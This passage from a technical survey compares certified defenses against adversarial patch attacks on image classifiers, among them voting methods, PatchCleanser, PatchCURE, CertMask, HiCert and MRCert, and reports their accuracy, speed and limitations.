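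On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, shrinking the receptive field from 33 to 9 pixels raised certified accuracy from 42.7% to 51.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 75.6%. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, regard this trade-off as the general weakness of defenses with small receptive fields. These defenses are fast because the most computationally demanding part of the network runs only once. PatchGuard with BagNet took 17 milliseconds per image on ImageNette.

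In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) call PatchGuard's guarantee "brittle" because it vanishes for patches slightly larger than the mask allows. A defender using derandomized smoothing can recompute the certificate for any patch size from the same votes, but PatchGuard's mask affects the prediction, so the defender must fix its size in advance. In practice, an oversized mask lowers certified accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, a mask designed for 3% patches certified 87.1% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask designed for 1% patches. The problem is therefore serious mainly when the defender doesn't know how large a patch could be.

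### BagCert

*Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) combines a BagNet-like network with plain vote counting. Its method, BagCert, turns every local score into 0 or 1, so no location can contribute more than one vote to a class. BagCert also uses a tighter certification test.

Levine and Feizi's test compares the total lead with twice the number of exposed votes. In a small example from Metzen and Yatsura, the true class leads by 5 and the patch exposes three locations. The test does not certify the image, because 5 is less than 6. The threshold of 6 assumes that all three exposed votes currently favor the true class. In the example, they add only 1 to the lead, and the other locations add 4. Even if the attacker turns all three against the true class, it still leads by 4 − 3 = 1, so the image is safe. The sharper test does this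 calculation for each patch location.

Xiang and colleagues give an example with the same totals. Eleven votes in a row repeat the pattern correct, correct, wrong, and a patch can change any three adjacent votes. Every such group contains a wrong vote, so the attacker can flip only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5.

The sharper test raised BagCert's certified accuracy by about three points without affecting clean accuracy. It adds almost no time for rectangular patches, because running totals immediately give the sum inside any rectangle.

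As in Chiang's method, the training loss comes from the certificate. Let $\Delta_{i,c}$ be the vote for the true class at location $i$ minus the vote for class $c$, and let $N$ be the number of locations. Training minimizes

$$-\min\Big(\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \Delta_{i,c},\; M\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the wrong classes. The loss rewards a larger lead over the closest rival until the lead reaches $M$, after which more votes bring no benefit. Metzen and Yatsura derived it by treating all patch sizes up to some maximum as equally likely, and $M$ is twice the share of votes that the largest patch exposes. Unlike interval training, this needs only one pass per image, whatever the number of patch locations. Since a jump from 0 to 1 gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, they substituted a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the weights.

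BagCert's strongest CIFAR-10 network had a 7×7 receptive field, so a 5×5 patch can affect 11 × 11 = 121 of its 1,024 votes. It certified 60% of images and had 86% clean accuracy. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds on one GPU, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing, a version of Levine and Feizi's method that keeps a square instead of a band. On ImageNet with 2% patches, BagCert certified 22.9%, less than the 26.0% in PatchGuard's final version.

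#### Wide patches

Column smoothing, the version with vertical bands, was even faster than BagCert, at 28 seconds, and nearly as accurate on square patches. But Metzen and Yatsura reject it as a general defense because its accuracy depends heavily on the patch's shape. They tested patches of 24 pixels, about the area of a 5×5 square, in shapes from a flat strip to a tall one. Column smoothing's certified accuracy fell to nearly 0% for patches 24 pixels wide and one high, and for those 12 wide and two high. BagCert's certified accuracy was at least 40% for every shape.

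The collapse happens because wide patches overlap too many bands. A patch 24 pixels wide overlaps 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 bands, and no lead is large enough to withstand the loss of 27 votes. A patch 12 pixels wide overlaps 15 bands, so the vote must be almost unanimous. A tall strip one pixel wide overlaps only four bands.

An attacker has no reason to prefer square patches, and vertical bands give almost no protection against wide ones. Horizontal bands would be similarly weak against tall patches. PatchGuard with BagNet varies much less with patch shape. For ImageNet patches of about 2,100 to 2,300 pixels, its certified accuracy ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%, although the defender had to match the mask to the patch's shape beforehand.

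BagCert's bounds are probably too pessimistic. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their networks, patches usually flipped votes near the middle of the affected area but did so much less often near its edge, where a receptive field contains only a sliver of the patch. The proof counts every vote in the affected area as lost. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval bounds might show which votes an attacker can change, which would combine the two approaches.

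### Transformers and top-k answers

Most of the later progress in voting came from better classifiers for the individual regions. Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's counting rule but replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and can relate any tile to any other from the first layer. The transformer can also skip tiles that are completely hidden. A convolutional network such as a ResNet has to process the blank areas too, and it combines distant parts of the image only after many layers.

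On ImageNet, with bands 19 pixels wide, a small transformer certified 31.6% of images against 32×32 patches, while a ResNet-50 of similar size certified 18.3%. A larger transformer certified 38.3%. The small transformer was about ten times as fast as the ResNet. Using only every tenth band made the larger transformer ten times faster, so that it processed 1,024 images in 3.2 seconds. This lowered its certified accuracy only slightly, to 36.9%.

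Later work changed how the transformer is trained. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) starts with a network that has learned to fill in hidden parts of images, which prepares it well to classify an image from one band. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the transformer to reconstruct the surroundings of a visible area, while narrowing that area in stages to a thin band.

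| Classifier for the bands | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Small transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Base transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Base transformer (Li and colleagues) | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| Large transformer (Li and colleagues) | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| Base transformer (Chen and colleagues) | 78.6% | 41.7% |

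*ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image.*

An undefended base transformer has a clean accuracy of about 82%, so the best of these defenses loses only a few points. Certified accuracy has roughly tripled since 2020 but is still below 50%. All six results rely on vertical bands. A patch 128 pixels wide and 8 high has the same area as a 32×32 square, but it overlaps 146 of the 224 bands when each band is 19 pixels wide, so no certificate is possible.

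For some applications, such as a shopping app that shows several matches for a photographed product, it may be enough to guarantee that the true label stays among the top $k$. When Xiang and colleagues counted the top five labels instead of only the first, PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches rose from 26.0% to 52.9%.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CostCert, which can prove stronger guarantees from the same votes. Earlier methods compare the true label with one rival at a time, which in effect lets the attacker use the same votes more than once. Suppose that "panda" has nine votes and "cat" and "dog" have four each, and that a patch lets an attacker change three of the panda votes. The attacker can give all three to either rival, which would then have seven votes to panda's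 six. Comparing pairs therefore leaves open the possibility that both rivals overtake "panda", and guarantees it only third place. But raising both rivals even to six would take four votes, one more than the attacker has, so "panda" stays in the top two.

CostCert finds the smallest number of votes needed to push the true label out of the top $k$ and checks, for each patch location, whether the attacker has that many. This avoids going through every way of dividing the votes among 1,000 classes. The benefit grows with the size of the patch. Against 96×96 patches on ImageNet, CostCert certified up to 57.3% of images, while PatchGuard certified none. CostCert is little help to a car that must act on a single answer, because with $k = 1$ the attacker can put all its votes into moving one other class ahead of the true label.

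## PatchCleanser and later masking methods

Voting defenses classify an image from small pieces, which keeps the patch out of most votes but lowers accuracy. PatchCleanser instead masks one small part of the image at a time and classifies the rest. If a mask covers the patch, none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, and its prediction will usually be correct. But the defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch.

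### Two rounds of masks

The defender first needs a set of masks such that any allowed patch fits entirely inside at least one of them. Masks somewhat larger than the patch can do this without starting at every pixel. Along one side of the image, masks of width $w$ placed $s$ pixels apart cover every patch of width $p$ if

$$w \ge p + s - 1.$$

By default, Xiang and colleagues use six mask positions in each direction. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the masks are 64 pixels wide and placed every 33 pixels, so 36 of them cover all 37,249 possible patch locations.

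In the first round, the classifier labels the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it runs a second round for each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeping that mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, PatchCleanser returns it. If the label changes, PatchCleanser rejects that label and tests the next mask whose label differs from the majority. If it rejects all of these labels, it returns the majority label.

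Suppose PatchCleanser applies 36 masks, one at a time, to a photograph of a dog with an adversarial patch. The classifier predicts "cat" under 34 masks, "dog" under one that covers the whole patch, and "fox" under one that covers half of it. Adding a second mask to the "dog" image shouldn't change the prediction, because the patch is already covered. Adding a second mask that covers the whole patch to the "fox" image probably changes the prediction to "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "fox". It returns "dog", although 35 of the 36 first-round predictions were wrong.

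To certify an image, the verifier checks that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Let $M$ be a mask that covers the attacker's patch. There are three ways to return a wrong label, and each is impossible:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because $M$ gives the right one.
- A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because adding $M$ removes the patch and brings back the right label.
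- The method can't fall back on a wrong majority, because $M$ would then be a dissenter. With $M$ in place the patch has gone, every second mask leaves the right label, and PatchCleanser returns it.

With 36 masks, certifying an image with PatchCleanser takes 666 predictions: 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different masks. Classifying an image takes 36 predictions if they are all the same, plus up to 36 more for each one that differs from the majority. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image for PatchCleanser, compared with 14 for BagCert. Their fastest setting, which used fewer and larger masks, took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

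In return, the defender can use any classifier, including the best one available. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, within one percentage point of the undefended transformer's. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, it certified 89.1% of images with a clean accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 60% and 86% for BagCert. Some of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from using a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, but the freedom to use such a classifier is the method's main advantage.

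PatchCleanser also handles unusual patch shapes better than vertical bands do. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from a long strip to a square. On 500 ImageNet images, they certified 49.8% against all these rectangles at once, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone. Two separate patches are harder to defend against because the defender must try masks in pairs and the certificate must allow for four masks at a time. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

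### Trading accuracy for speed

Most of PatchCleanser's running time comes from running the entire network on each masked image. PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, runs the early layers once and applies the masks to their output, so only the later layers run many times.

This works only if the patch has not influenced every output before the defender applies the masks. An ordinary vision transformer mixes information from all its tiles starting in the first layer, so PatchCURE restricts this mixing in the early layers to small groups of tiles, such as a 2×2 block or a single row or column. As in PatchGuard, the defender calculates how many of the early layers' outputs the patch can reach and makes the masks large enough to cover them. The proof for pairs of masks then applies to those layers' outputs instead of pixels.

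The defender chooses where to split the network. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser. Splitting after the last of the transformer's 12 attention layers means that only averaging and a simple classification step must be repeated, which makes the defense about as fast as an undefended network. This split lowers accuracy, as in other defenses with small receptive fields, but the fastest versions still certified over 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier defenses of similar speed. Intermediate splits fall between these versions and PatchCleanser in speed. PatchCleanser needs 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

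### Can one round be enough?

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round. They arrange the masks so that $k$ of them cover each possible patch, with $k = 6$ in their main experiments. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns the shared label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common class.

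The idea is that the $k$ masks covering the patch restore the right label, while all the others leave the patch in view and produce the attacker's label. The right label then appears exactly $k$ times. This works against a patch that fools the classifier whenever any of it is visible, but an attacker who knows the rule can aim for something else. Take a small case with ten masks, of which two cover the patch, and a photograph of a dog:

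| The eight answers the attacker can influence | All ten answers | CertMask returns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 "cat" | 2 "dog", 8 "cat" | "dog" |
| 7 "cat", 1 "dog" | 3 "dog", 7 "cat" | "cat" |
| 2 "cat", 6 "dog" | 8 "dog", 2 "cat" | "cat" |

In the second row, neither class appears exactly twice, so the majority class wins. This could easily happen by accident, since a mask that hides most of the patch may also restore the right label. In the third row, the attacker has given the wrong class exactly two votes. A real patch might not achieve these counts, because one pattern has to produce all eight predictions, but a proof would have to rule them out.

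The proofs in the paper's appendix establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed to cover every location $k$ times. They therefore guarantee that the attacker can't affect $k$ of the predictions, but no theorem shows that the rule picks out those $k$ predictions. Lyu and colleagues also don't state the test that an image must pass to count as certified.

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for CertMask on ImageNet with 2% patches, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. They probably count a clean image as certified if the model labels it correctly under each mask applied alone. With 3% patches, they report 78.6% both when one mask covers each location and when they use six identical copies of each mask. This test would give the same figure in both cases because the copies produce no new predictions.

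Passing this test is enough for certified detection, because the model still predicts the right label when a mask covers the patch, and that label will differ from any wrong answer. The 75.5% is plausible as a detection rate but not established as a recovery rate. Xiang and colleagues got a similar detection rate of 74.3% when they applied Minority Reports to ImageNet. The highest recovery rate that Lyu and colleagues cite for 2% patches on ImageNet, apart from their own, is 64.9%. It comes from a version of PatchCleanser that Aniruddha Saha and colleagues improved by training on harder masks.

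The saving in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. Its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 32×32 patch, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs for a certificate.

#### HiCert: more detection, more false alarms

HiCert, a method from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper, is designed only to detect attacks. Ordinary one-round detection can't certify an image if even one mask leads to a wrong label. HiCert can certify the image if the classifier's confidence in every such wrong label is below a threshold. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the prediction on the unmasked image or has confidence below the threshold.

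To see why this is enough, suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog "cat", and one mask covers the patch. If the classifier labels that masked image "dog", the disagreement triggers the alarm. If the label is still "cat", the classifier already made the same mistake with low confidence on the clean image under that mask. The attacker can't raise the confidence because the mask hides the patch, so the low confidence triggers the alarm.

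On ImageNet with 2% patches and a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified detection for 82.0% of images, nearly all of the 82.5% that the classifier labeled correctly. Plain agreement between masks certified 69.3%. However, HiCert raised false alarms on 48.6% of correctly classified clean images, compared with 16.0% for plain agreement. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced false alarms to 25.6% and certified detection to 77.9%.

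Zhou and colleagues argue that safety should come before convenience in critical systems, and note that earthquake detectors also produce many false alerts. Their argument is reasonable if false alarms cause little trouble. A checkpoint using the higher threshold would have to inspect about half of the harmless items its classifier had identified correctly.

### Images that may already contain a patch

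The certificates for PatchCleanser, PatchCURE and HiCert start from a clean image, so the user of a deployed system can't use them to determine whether a patch has already changed the answer.

A certificate for the incoming image also covers the clean image, because removing a patch is itself an allowed patch. Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the patched one. They differ only inside one square, so filling that square of $x'$ with the original pixels recovers $x$. In the notation of the threat model, $x$ belongs to $A(x')$. If a defender proves that every image in $A(x')$ gets the same label, then $x$ gets that label too, even though the defender has never seen $x$.

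Vote counting can provide this proof. With bands four pixels wide on CIFAR-10, a 2×2 patch can change at most five votes, so a lead of more than 10 is safe. Suppose "dog" beats "cat" by 27 votes to 5 on the clean image. The worst patch changes the count to 22 to 10, which is still a lead of 12, so the patched image is also certified.

Interval bounds should also work on an incoming image that already contains a patch, although this is an inference from the method and Chiang and colleagues did not report it. One of the verifier's passes would cover the square containing the real patch, and the ranges in that pass would include the original pixels. If the predicted class wins in every pass, the clean image must receive the same label.

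PatchCleanser's test fails because it requires every prediction to agree. The incoming image has no label, so the verifier has to compare the masked predictions with the prediction on the image itself. Suppose the clean image would pass, but a patch changes the classifier's answer from "dog" to "cat". The classifier still answers "dog" when a mask covers the patch, so the patched image fails the test. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens for every patch that changes the classifier's answer on a certified image. PatchCleanser still recovers the label "dog" but can't certify it.

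#### How MRCert uses more masks

Zhou and colleagues' solution, MRCert, treats images differently depending on whether they seem to contain a patch. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, MRCert returns that label. Otherwise, it searches for a mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If it finds one, it treats that mask as covering a patch and returns the label. If not, it searches for two masks that cover two patches.

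The certificate is stricter. If the image seems clean, its predicted label must stay the same under any three masks. If it seems patched, there must be one mask for which the predicted label stays the same when any three more are added. The extra masks are necessary because the proof covers every image in $A(x')$, which may contain a second patch as well as the first.

MRCert certifies a clean image and every patched version of it if the image's label stays the same under every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. Once a mask covers the patch, the clean and patched images look the same, and the label stays the same under any three more masks.

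| Patch | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified before and after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16×16 | voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32×32 | voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

*Results on clean ImageNet images from Zhou and colleagues. The voting method is a recent descendant of derandomized smoothing.*

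MRCert avoids the loss of clean accuracy that voting causes, but it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE. Its round-trip guarantee also weakens quickly as the patch grows. A 16×16 patch covers only about 0.5% of the image, and at the usual patch size of 2%, the guarantee holds for fewer than one image in six.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with 16×16 patches. PatchCURE labeled 67.6% of the patched images correctly and MRCert 62.4%. But MRCert gave the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, while PatchCURE did so for none. MRCert can therefore identify some answers that the patch hasn't changed, though it labels slightly fewer images correctly.

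### What the certificates leave out

None of these guarantees covers a patch larger than the defender allowed for. PatchCleanser can use oversized masks as a precaution, and it still certified more ImageNet images than earlier methods when Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true patch area. However, an attacker may exceed whatever limit the defender chooses. Additional patches can also prevent certification. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor their voting method could certify any 224×224 image against two 48×48 patches.

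The certificates also don't cover other changes, such as rotating the image or adding faint noise outside the patch. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point about certified defenses in general, although they focus on small changes to the whole image. An attacker needs only one successful method and may choose one that the certificate doesn't cover.

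They mainly argue that a certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct or that an input is free from attack. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would be perfectly robust but usually wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem, but a certificate for an incoming image can't. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if a defense mislabels the clean image, a patched version may receive a certificate for the same wrong label.

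However, if an image contains at most one patch of the allowed size, a certificate such as MRCert's does let the user know that the patch has not changed the answer, though not whether a patch is present. Cullen and colleagues accept a similar point for attackers who stay within a certified limit, but stress that the unchanged answer may still be wrong.

They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures, which would turn certification into "security theater". This is a claim about how people behave, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. They also argue that only trusted users should see certificates, because certificates help attackers by revealing which changes are not worth trying. This argument is weaker for patches,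 because the usual threat model already gives the attacker everything needed to compute the certificates.
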